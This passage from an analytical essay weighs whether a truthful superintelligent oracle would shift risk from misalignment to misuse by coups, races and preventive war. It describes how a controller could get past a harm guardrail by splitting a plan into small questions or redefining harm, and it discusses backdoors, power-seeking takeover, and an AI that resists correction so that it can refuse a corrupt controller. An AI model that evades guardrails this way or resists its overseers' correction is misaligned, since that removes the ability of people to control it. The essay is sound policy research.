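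An oracle would advise a politician instead of talking to voters itself, so the closest comparison is the coaching. Forty-three of the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). This suggests that good advice does not easily improve performance in a live argument.

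However, the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. Campaign staff could send an oracle's replies word for word, which might recover most of AI's advantage. Giving a million voters one 14-minute conversation each would take about 233,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 130 people. A large campaign could afford that, but it would have to find a million voters willing to talk for that long, and its staff would see what they were sending. The experiments also did not test prepared speeches, where an adviser might help more.

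When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again a median of ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor humans had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the researchers caution that experienced politicians or negotiators might do better than the people they tested. A superintelligent oracle might be far more persuasive than these models, but an officer deciding whether to join a coup has much more to lose than a participant with a pound at stake.

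### Taking power by lawful steps

A leader who gives only lawful orders faces less risk that subordinates will refuse them. Forethought uses "backsliding" to mean a head of state working within the political system to remove the checks on his power. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. An oracle could identify those powers, find gaps in constitutional safeguards and suggest what to do first.

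An official who would refuse to help arrest the opposition might still process a tax audit of an opposition politician who really does owe money. Each step may need only people doing their ordinary jobs, and none of them may see the whole plan. There may also be no public event, such as the announcement of a coup, that shows each opponent that the others have noticed too. This is probably the route on which an oracle would come closest to being as useful as an agent, because it takes a lot of planning and little force, though auditing thousands of people would still take many clerks.

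Opponents, or a journalist with the right data, can sometimes detect the pattern without superhuman help. Suppose 30% of the people who owe tax support the opposition, but nine of the ten people prosecuted are opposition supporters. If prosecutors chose cases at random, the chance of a result at least that lopsided would be about 1 in 7,000.

The leader's opponents could do much more with an oracle of their own. Opposition parties could ask which joint candidate all their supporters would accept, and judges could ask what a complicated new law would allow. The leader's exclusive access prevents this, so one proposed remedy is to give opponents equal access. The timing would matter, because good advice would not help a court much if the leader had already replaced its judges.

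### Whether concentrated power would last

In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argues that power gained through AI would probably reinforce itself. Control over a leading company or government makes it easier to gain wealth and shape what people hear. Wealth buys political influence, and people who can't tell what is happening can't organize against it. She adds that the result might be very hard to reverse, because strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did the work and the fighting, AI could preserve a dictator's aims after his death, and a single world power would have no foreign enemies.

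The arguments about strikes and succession depend largely on AI that acts. If a ruler had only an oracle, workers could still strike and soldiers could still refuse to fire on them. The ruler would eventually die, and his successor might use the oracle for something else. An oracle could help him gain wealth and divide his opponents, but unless he used it to build agents, his power would be less permanent than Hadshar fears.

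Hadshar raises several objections to her own argument. AI might be only modestly better than people at skills such as persuasion. Existing institutions might cope, since most of today's powerful people would lose from extreme concentration of power and so have good reason to resist it. Attempts to prevent it could also backfire. For example, stronger government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for an executive to seize power but might make it easier for officials. She concludes that extreme concentration is far from certain but likely enough to be very concerning.

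Singh's theory suggests a further objection. If people obey because they expect others to obey, a regime can seem permanent and then fall very quickly. The Soviet Union had an enormous army in August 1991 but no longer existed by the end of December. An oracle might warn a ruler early enough to prevent such a collapse, but even very good forecasts can miss this kind of event, as the example of the ten officers shows.

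Hadshar also notes that people may be less willing to use AI to seize power if they fear it will turn on them. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, discussing *AI-enabled coups*, argued that this fear would be justified, because anyone who relied on AI to take over a country would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. A truthful oracle with no aims of its own would remove that reason to hesitate.

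## Whether a safe oracle replaces misalignment with misuse

An oracle that cannot turn on its controller might reduce the risk of harm from the oracle itself but increase the risk that people harm one another. Whether it would do so depends on what people would have built instead.

### A design Hitler and Gandhi could share

Part of the oracle's appeal is that its designers do not have to agree about what is good. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong imagined libertarians, communists, religious groups, neo-Nazis and others each trying to build a safe AI. An AI that acted on its own would need most of its makers' values, so each group would build a different one. But all of them would accept that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers questions accurately, so Armstrong concluded that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi does not matter to the design.

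Armstrong supported this with a rough measure called Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. A group's values take a long time to spell out, so by this measure a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle. He cautioned against taking the estimate too literally. A short description can also be very hard to satisfy, just as a theorem that takes one line to state can be very hard to prove.

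The same neutrality means nothing in the design favors Gandhi over Hitler. Armstrong acknowledged that owners could use oracles selfishly or destructively, but his paper is about what the machine itself might do. The groups he describes also agree on less than it seems, because each would want its own oracle to answer every question and the other groups' oracles to refuse many of them.

Obedient agents are neutral in much the same way, since Hitler and Gandhi could both have said "obey my orders". But an agent must also infer what its user left unsaid. If told to end a famine, it must infer that its user would not accept killing the hungry. An oracle can describe a plan and let a person reject it. An oracle is therefore easier to specify, but Hitler or Gandhi could use either machine.

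### The dilemma

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this problem for any AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work, and assumes that such an AI could dominate humanity. If the AI's goals differ from those its designers intended, it will probably seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Humanity could then lose control of its future. If the AI instead does what certain people want, those people could use it to dominate everyone else.

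Simon Friederich wrote in 2023 that a completely aligned AI, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want. Large-scale misuse seems to require some alignment. A dictator cannot carry out a ten-step plan if his AI ignores his orders after the second step, so research that makes AI obey its users also makes it more useful to him.

Both halves of the dilemma can be disputed. Sharadin disputes the claim about power-seeking, arguing that extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than moderate power does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a goal such as "maximize pleasure" has no natural stopping point, unlike "have fun tonight", and that a vastly superior AI might find extreme power easy to obtain. They consider the argument credible but do not claim that anyone has established it.

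They also think Friederich's conclusion does not follow from the definition of alignment. An AI that serves one group puts everyone else at risk, but there are no outsiders if it serves everyone whose interests matter morally. Whether alignment makes misuse more likely therefore depends on how people align AI in practice. They think it probably does make misuse more likely, because people with enough technical access could retrain an AI that serves everyone to serve only themselves.

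The potential for misuse also depends on whether the AI follows its users when they change their minds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call an AI statically aligned if its goals match its users' current goals, and dynamically aligned if they keep matching as the users' goals change. Dynamic alignment allows longer and more elaborate misuse. A truthful oracle serves new goals even more readily, because it has no loyalty to any user. After a coup, a president's agent might keep pursuing her aims, but her oracle would answer the general who replaced her as well as it answered her.

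### Alignment methods that make misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider several methods that developers use or propose to make AI behave as intended, and find that most could also help someone with bad intentions.

| Method | How it works | How it could help misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People compare a model's outputs, and training favors the kind they prefer | Someone with harmful preferences can train the model to satisfy them |
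| Constitutional AI | A language model makes the comparisons instead of people | Its developers conceded that it makes harmful systems easier to train |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter the model's internal activity, for example to make it more honest | The same technique can make it less honest |
| Corrigibility | The AI lets people correct its goals | Whoever gains control can give it new goals |

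Which of these methods someone can use depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can send it messages can try to trick it into answering a forbidden question. Retraining it requires more access, and altering its internal activity requires the model itself, which usually only the developer has. An oracle's controller would have the access needed for all three methods.

Robustness research is an exception. It aims to keep a system's behavior stable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, without specifying what that behavior should be. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no equally direct way for this research to cause a misuse catastrophe, although a very robust system with bad goals would be hard to redirect. They looked at only a few methods and call their conclusion speculative.

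Companies often train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to a criminal, and harmlessness is supposed to compensate by making it refuse dangerous requests. A purely truthful oracle would answer those requests honestly instead of refusing them.

### Whether the dilemma covers oracles

*Misalignment or misuse?* assumes an AI that pursues goals. Its argument about misalignment would largely not apply to an oracle without goals, which would have no reason to seek power. Its argument about misuse would still apply, because it requires only that the AI help its users achieve what they want.

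Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that oracles might even be worse than agents when it comes to misuse. A superhuman AI with little agency cannot intentionally resist misuse, so reducing its agency lowers the risk of misalignment but raises the risk of misuse. They think the effect on misuse is different for less capable systems, because today's agents can do more damage than chatbots when misused and give attackers more ways to manipulate them.

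Their claim about superhuman AI is plausible only if the agent would want to resist misuse and would succeed. An agent that does whatever it is told would not resist, so using an oracle instead would remove no safeguard against misuse. They also assume an AI powerful enough to dominate humanity, perhaps with robots, whereas an oracle's controller would still need people and machines to carry out the oracle's advice. The dilemma therefore applies to oracles, but it gives less reason to expect a misuse catastrophe from an oracle than from an equally intelligent, obedient agent.

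### Who sets the guardrail

This dilemma already applies to Scientist AI. Its safety argument excludes deliberate misuse and also assumes that nobody has rigged the initial probabilities or the data so that accurate calculations lead to harm.

The design includes a guardrail that might stop some misuse. Bengio and colleagues (2025) considered a user who repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do to achieve a goal, and has other software carry out each answer. They proposed using the AI itself to estimate the probability that a question or answer would lead to harm, and withholding the answer if that probability is too high.

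The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues compares the chance of a harmful event if the system releases an answer, p₁, with the chance if it withholds the answer, p₀. It withholds the answer if

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designer chooses. Each logarithm is a log-odds, which makes the rule sensitive to proportional changes in small risks. Suppose α is 0.5 and the harmful event is a successful coup. The guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%, a difference of about 2.3. It would release an answer that raised the chance from 30% to 40%, a difference of 0.44. A general who was already close to power could therefore get advice that added ten percentage points to his chances.

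He could also split his plan into small questions. If twenty answers each raised the log-odds of a coup by 0.4 and their effects added up, the chance of a coup would rise from 0.1% to about 75% without triggering the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues recognize that individually acceptable answers could add up to a large risk. They define a separate limit for the whole series and suggest dividing it among the answers, but leave several ways of doing this to future work.

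The designer also decides what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult normative question and do not resolve it. They also treat the limit on total risk as a normative choice. One of their examples of harm is the concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor. A guardrail using that definition might block answers that would help its own controller take over a country, because an honest Predictor would also honestly estimate what the controller would do with an answer.

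But a controller who can change the guardrail can redefine harm. A dictator could define it as a threat to his government, so that the system helped the police and withheld answers from the opposition. He could also raise α until nothing triggered the guardrail. Since the guardrail is separate from the Predictor, he could remove it and still get accurate predictions. The guardrail can restrain operators and outside users, but it can restrain the controller only if somebody else has authority over the guardrail.

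In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, Goldman (2026) reports that Bengio thinks LawZero faces difficult decisions about whom to work with and how to share its research. Bengio wants to keep the work from becoming "a tool of domination".

### Adding up the risks

A simple formula can show when an oracle would be safer overall. Let m be the chance of a misalignment catastrophe, and u the chance of a misuse catastrophe if misalignment does not cause one first. The total risk is then

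m + (1 − m)u.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose an agent that refuses many harmful orders has a misalignment risk of m = 0.20 and a misuse risk of u = 0.05, while an oracle that refuses nothing has m = 0.02 and u = 0.15. The agent's total risk is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24, and the oracle's is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.15 = 0.167. The oracle is safer even though its misuse risk is three times as high. It would stop being safer if its misuse risk rose above about 0.22.

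That comparison treats the two catastrophes as equally bad. Someone might think a brutal permanent dictatorship is worse than extinction, or that most dictatorships would be less bad because people might eventually escape them. With these numbers, the agent is the better choice if a misuse catastrophe is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a misalignment catastrophe.

The oracle's controller might also use it to build an agent, which would bring back much of the misalignment risk. If that agent had a 20% chance of causing a misalignment catastrophe, the oracle would lose its advantage once the controller was more than about 44% likely to build it. This assumes that the oracle's advice doesn't make the agent safer.

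A safe oracle could be a good temporary measure but a poor permanent one. Much of the misalignment risk may come when people first build and release a system, and may fall once they learn how to align it. The risk of misuse continues for as long as someone holds the power, and each new controller may be worse than the last. Suppose the chance of catastrophic misuse is 1% per year with the oracle and 0.3% with the agent, while the total misalignment risk stays at 2% for the oracle and 20% for the agent. The oracle is then safer for about 29 years, after which its accumulated risk is higher than the agent's.

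### Whether misuse really increases

The claim that an oracle shifts the danger from misalignment to misuse can mean that misuse becomes more likely, or only that it makes up more of the remaining risk. Comparing an oracle with an obedient agent is fairer than comparing it with an agent that refuses bad orders. The controller of an obedient agent can also ask it questions, so the agent offers everything an oracle does.

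*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes what a person can achieve with AI as a function of the person's own capability, the AI's capability, and the external access available to them. The paper does not estimate this function, but it still helps in comparing an oracle with an equally capable obedient agent. If the same person has either one, only the access differs, because the agent can use computers and machinery directly. If anything, this should make u lower for the oracle.

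Even if u is 0.15 for both, the obedient agent's total risk is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.32, almost twice the oracle's. The overall chance of a misuse catastrophe is slightly higher with the oracle, at 14.7% instead of 12%, because a misalignment catastrophe is less likely to happen first. So the oracle removes 18 percentage points of misalignment risk and adds only 2.7 points of misuse risk.

Misuse could rise much more if people used the oracle sooner because it was safe. A government that would never trust a superintelligent agent might start using an oracle at once, and a ruler who wanted to abuse it would not have to wait for anyone to solve alignment.

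A safe oracle might also reach more people. If twenty rulers each had one, and each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 33%. But rulers with oracles might restrain one another, so their risks would not be independent.

A safe oracle could also receive less scrutiny. An inspector might approve it after checking that it answers truthfully and cannot escape, without asking who will use it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention, but do not analyze, the related danger that alignment methods that work, but not reliably enough, could give a false impression of safety and make people careless about misuse.

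These effects come from people's decisions, so a government could prevent them without making the oracle less safe, by delaying its use or inspecting its controller as thoroughly as the machine. The design itself removes only one protection, an AI that would have refused to help with misuse.

### An AI that can refuse its controller

The case for building an AI that can refuse is strongest when machines have replaced the people who would otherwise refuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that a superhuman agent with a stable goal of resisting misuse would largely succeed. Nobody could bribe it, it would have no family to threaten, and a new ruler would find it no easier to corrupt than the old one did.

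But its designers would have to decide which orders it should refuse, and Armstrong's groups would disagree about that. Communists and libertarians, for example, might disagree about whether it should obey an order to seize a factory. Whoever made that decision would gain influence over every later controller, including elected ones.

The designers might also succeed only partly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about an AI that is obedient enough to carry out a complicated plan but has gaps in its resistance to misuse. It might have a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret signal, which someone inserted during training. They also doubt there would be much demand for an assistant that resists its user, since customers generally want AI to do what they ask.

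The most serious problem is that an AI cannot reliably resist a corrupt controller unless it also resists being changed, because the controller could otherwise retrain it. But then nobody could correct the AI if it misunderstood its instructions or had the wrong values. If it locked its controller out, outside observers might not know whether it had stopped a tyrant or was beginning its own takeover.

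In the earlier example, the agent that refuses many harmful orders has a misuse risk of 0.05. Its total risk would be lower than the oracle's only if its chance of causing a misalignment catastrophe were below about 12%, instead of the 20% in the example. Designers would have to achieve that reduction while also giving the agent a reason to resist correction.

A more modest option is an AI that declines to help but lets people retrain it, replace it or switch it off. An oracle can do this by withholding answers, so it would not need goals of its own. Refusals would stop many operators and outside users. They would be weak against a controller with full access because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, a small amount of further training can undo the refusals in today's models. But the controller would probably need engineers to do the retraining, and they could refuse or warn someone.

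A safe oracle would leave much of the job of refusing harmful requests to people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think social conditions matter more for misuse than for a sudden AI takeover. Institutions can do little once someone has released a sufficiently powerful AI with the goal of overpowering humanity, but misuse depends on who has access, what other resources they have and who is watching them. This is a good reason to prefer an oracle even if the estimated risks are close, because people could keep reducing the remaining danger after building it, though only until its controller became too powerful to restrain.

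## Why a rival's oracle invites a race or an attack

A country's institutions may restrain an oracle's controller for a while, but foreign governments have little say in those institutions. If these governments learn that a rival is close to building a superintelligent oracle, they can try to build one first or stop the rival from finishing.

### A race in which caution costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

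Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by dropping its precautions.

Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must accept a safety of s − Δ. It will do so if that is better than the s(1 − e) it can expect from losing, where e is enmity, which is true whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3, it sets its safety at 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, but only at 0.3 if enmity is 1.

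If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose s = μ/(en), again with a maximum of 1. The table shows the chance of a disaster when μ = 1, calculated with the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
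| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

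The race is safest when nobody knows how capable any team is, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI developers were close to this state of ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was.

The teams in this model choose once and cannot react to one another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on an experiment in which people could react. Participants took their opponent's previous choice into account, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. A laboratory game is very different from a national AI project, but the result fits the model's prediction that teams that know they are weak will be less careful.

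### What changes if the oracle seems safe

People who think an oracle is safe have less reason to build it carefully. To illustrate this in the model, suppose a better design reduces the chance of a disaster from 1 − s to 0.8(1 − s), so that even a team that takes no precautions has a 20% chance of success. Two teams compete, μ is 1, and nobody knows anyone's capability. With enmity at 0.5, the better design raises the chance of a disaster from 0% to 20%, because both teams now give up a quarter of their precautions. If enmity also rises to 1, they give up three quarters, and the chance of a disaster is 60%.

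A much safer design would still help. If a team that took no precautions had only a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the overall risk could not exceed 10%, however hard the teams raced. The most dangerous design may therefore be a moderately safe one, because it encourages teams to skip precautions that it still needs.

An oracle is likely to raise enmity because the winner can use it against the losers. A government that loses the race to a hostile state might lose its independence, not just money as a company would against a commercial competitor. The government might even prefer a disaster to its rival's success, which would put enmity (e) above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues left out.

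An obedient agent would cause just as much hostility, but fear of losing control of it gives both sides a reason to slow down. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds shared dangers such as misalignment, misuse and proliferation to a game-theory model of the race, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. A safe oracle would remove one of those dangers, misalignment.

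Governments do not have to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing raises several risks for the racer too, and makes its opponents more likely to race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) This is their reply to the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If the oracle is safe, racing to build it is less risky for the racer, but it still makes opponents more likely to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it to start.

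### Attacking before the balance shifts

A government that expects to lose the race might attack instead. In a preventive attack, a state strikes now because it expects its rival to be much stronger later. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell attributed such wars to a commitment problem, in which both sides could gain from a peaceful deal but the side growing stronger cannot be trusted to keep it.

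Suppose two states are in a dispute over something worth 1. The first would win a war today with probability p, and a war would cost it c, so fighting now is worth p − c. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to p′. Its rival would then concede at most p′ + d to avoid a war, where d is the rival's own cost, because it would do better by fighting than by giving up more. The first state therefore prefers war now if p − c > p′ + d, or

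p − p′ > c + d.

For example, suppose the first state's chance of winning a war now is p = 0.5, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.15. Fighting now is then worth 0.35 to the first state. If the rival's oracle would cut the first state's chance of winning to 0.1, the most that state could get by waiting is 0.25, so it attacks. If its chance would fall only to 0.3, it could get as much as 0.45 by waiting, so it may not need to fight.

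In the first case, both states would be better off if the rival promised to concede 0.4 later and kept its word. But once the rival had its oracle, it could withdraw the offer, and no court or police force could enforce the promise. Even a sincere president might have a less scrupulous successor. A promise to use the oracle only for medicine would be weaker still, because outsiders couldn't check whether the rival was keeping it.

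The condition leaves out concessions that the rival makes before it grows stronger. Here the rival could prevent the war by immediately giving up something worth 0.10 that it could not take back. It could also share the oracle, which would keep p′ from falling so far.

The attacker also has to believe that the oracle will work. Suppose the attacker thinks its chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.1 with probability q, and otherwise stay the same. The expected fall is 0.4q, which exceeds the total cost of 0.30 only if q is above 0.75. Rendall and colleagues point out that superintelligence is still theoretical and that policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. They regard this complacency as dangerous in other ways, but it makes a preventive war less likely.

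The leading state could have a similar motive. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, considers wars to secure the advantages of advanced AI as well as wars to deny them to a rival. If an oracle's controller would win a war with probability 0.9 today but only 0.5 once its rival also has an oracle, the fall is again 0.4, and the controller might attack to keep its monopoly.

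War between nuclear powers would do far more damage than in these examples. If the damage to each side were more than 0.5, no change in the balance of power could satisfy the condition. Fearon argued in an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even superintelligence would probably not overcome nuclear deterrence. A first strike that destroyed all of an opponent's weapons would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it. The opponent could also add decoys, hide weapons at sea or smuggle them into the attacker's country. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion by much richer countries. If Fearon is right, a rival's oracle would only slightly reduce a well-armed nuclear state's ability to defend itself, so such a state would have little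 reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident. They agree it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to attack in a crisis. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, already gives China and the United States something to fight over.

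### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew this would not last. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, also proposed preventive nuclear strikes. But Russell mostly urged threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy.

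The US government never adopted a policy of preventive war against the Soviet Union. NSC-68, a secret policy review from April 1950, argued against it because atomic bombing alone would probably not force the Soviet government to surrender, and Soviet armies could still take most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Later that year, President Harry Truman publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

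This is encouraging, since the country with the monopoly chose not to fight to keep it. In terms of the condition, the expected cost of war was high, and the expected shift in power was smaller than the one an oracle might cause. The Americans were going to face another nuclear power, whereas an oracle's rivals might expect one country to dominate them all.

The Soviet Union's position was closer to that of a state without an oracle. It responded by spying on the American project and racing to build its own bomb, which closely copied an American design. It tested that bomb in August 1949, when the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. If American leaders had planned to decide on war shortly before their monopoly ended, they would have been almost four years late.

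Governments have sometimes attacked nuclear programs when they expected to suffer little in return. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's program in the early 1960s, but China tested a bomb in 1964. So history gives more reason to expect sabotage or a limited strike than an all-out war.

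### What outsiders cannot see

Governments can use satellites to photograph a rival's nuclear reactors and missile silos, but not to see what it asks an oracle. Training an oracle would probably take an enormous data center. In another of the Perry World House essays, Miles Brundage explains that governments can estimate roughly how much computing power their rivals have, because few companies make the best chips. However, they may not know who controls a given data center or what it is computing, and better algorithms can get more out of the same chips. After training, staff could copy the oracle to a smaller site, where it might be much harder to find.

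*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows for some of this secrecy in its model of competing AI companies. Rivals see a company's new capabilities only after a delay, because companies use systems internally before releasing them. A government might never release its oracle, in which case rivals would see its capabilities only when the results became visible.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Perry World House, argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost identical, and both are spread so widely through a country's economy and defenses that an inspection would reveal far more than whether the country was keeping an agreement. Countries accept inspections of nuclear power plants partly because these reveal little about their other forces. An oracle is an extreme case because the same machine could design a vaccine or a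 way to find submarines, depending only on the text of the questions.

Rivals would therefore get little warning. A government that sees tanks gathering at its border can tell that an attack may be near. If its rival has an oracle, the government might see nothing until new weapons left the factory. It could wait for better evidence and risk being too late, or attack because the oracle exists, regardless of what the oracle's controller intends.

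A controller can prove that it has a very capable oracle by publishing the solution to a problem that had defeated every human expert. But nobody can prove that they don't have one, since a government hiding an oracle would also publish nothing. A weak state might try to deter an attack by exaggerating its oracle's abilities and provoke one instead. Before the American-led invasion of 2003, Iraq similarly could not convince the invaders that it no longer had the chemical and biological weapons they expected to find.

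Both sides could also be too optimistic about winning. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is stronger. Suppose war would do each side damage worth 15% of what is in dispute, and each puts its own chance of winning at 70%. Each will reject any settlement that gives it less than 55%, and no settlement can give both that much. They may then fight even if neither expects the balance of power to change.

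Uncertainty can discourage an attack as well. Vaynman and Volpe expect considerable doubt about how large any temporary lead in AI is and how long it will last, which should make the leader less willing to gamble on it. They also expect breakthroughs to be fairly visible, because companies lead the field and have commercial reasons to announce them. That is plausible for an oracle that a company sells to the public, but much less so for one that a government builds in secret.

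### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to restrain one another without going to war. They argue that any state trying to gain dominance through AI must assume its rivals will sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power avoids attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

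A government would begin with spying. It could then use insiders or hackers to corrupt the training data or quietly degrade the training process, so that the finished AI performs poorly. Next it would escalate to open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes on the building, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They doubt that a state could protect itself by moving its data centers underground, since construction would take three to five times as long and the project would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

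They say governments would sabotage a rival's project for two reasons: the rival might lose control of its AI, or it might keep control and use the AI against them. A safe oracle removes only the first reason.

Sabotage harms both sides much less than war, so a government would need less evidence before using it. In the earlier example, the government would start a war only if it saw more than a 75% chance that the oracle would work. Suppose sabotage could preserve the current balance of power with a loss of 0.02 to each side. The government would then act if it saw more than a 10% chance, so it might sabotage a project that it thought was probably harmless.

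Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to keep such a standoff stable. Governments should tell each other which actions would provoke which response, improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and build large data centers far from cities. They could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. To protect secrets, an AI inspector might report only whether a site was creating a dangerous new model. This might help while an oracle was in training, but it would miss a finished oracle being used to plan a war, because the site would not be creating a new model.

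Sabotage might not work. Rendall and colleagues write that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's program. If cyberattacks failed, governments would have to choose between doing nothing and launching missiles, which could start a nuclear war.

The threat of retaliation might also fail to deter sabotage. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, notes in his Perry World House essay that a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own weaker AI project in exchange for damaging the leader's, since the leader would lose more. He credits this point to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Threats of harsher punishment are less believable, and threats of any kind are weak against a saboteur who expects to stay anonymous. This objection applies mainly to protecting AI projects by threatening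 retaliation. The prospect of sabotage might still discourage a bid for dominance, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind.

Other critics question whether governments should rely on such threats at all. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever advanced AI brings, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The country would need to make its own AI industry harder to cripple and develop defenses against AI-enabled weapons. A country that could survive a rival's oracle would have less need to destroy it, although nobody knows what defenses would be good enough.

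Hendrycks and colleagues respond to some of these worries in *Superintelligence Strategy* itself. They say MAIM describes the position the major powers are already in, and they do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope the danger of sabotage will persuade governments to accept inspections, which would make sabotage less likely.

How governments act will depend on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to AGI. Those who thought whoever got AGI first would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Mueller accordingly advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military value of its AI. He adds that China might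 be content to let American companies go first and then copy their work, in which case it would have more reason to spy on them than to attack them.

A finished oracle would be much harder to sabotage than one in training. If its controller has stored copies in several places, destroying one data center would not get rid of it. A government that relies on sabotage therefore has to act before training ends, when it knows least about what the oracle will be able to do.

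## Using the oracle's advice to stop rival AI projects

A controller may want to stop other projects even if it does not want to dominate anyone. Having a safe oracle does not prevent others from building a misaligned superintelligent agent, which could kill everyone, including the controller. The controller might therefore ask the oracle how to make sure that nobody builds one.

### If an unsafe agent follows

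In an early online discussion of AI strategy, a skeptic questioned whether it would matter that the first superintelligent AIs were oracles if unsafe agents followed immediately. Once people knew how to build oracles, the skeptic argued, some would fail to contain theirs and others would deliberately turn theirs into agents. The skeptic thought it would be much easier to turn an oracle into an unsafe agent than a safe one, because designers of a safe agent would still have to solve ethics, and it was hard to see how an oracle would help with that.

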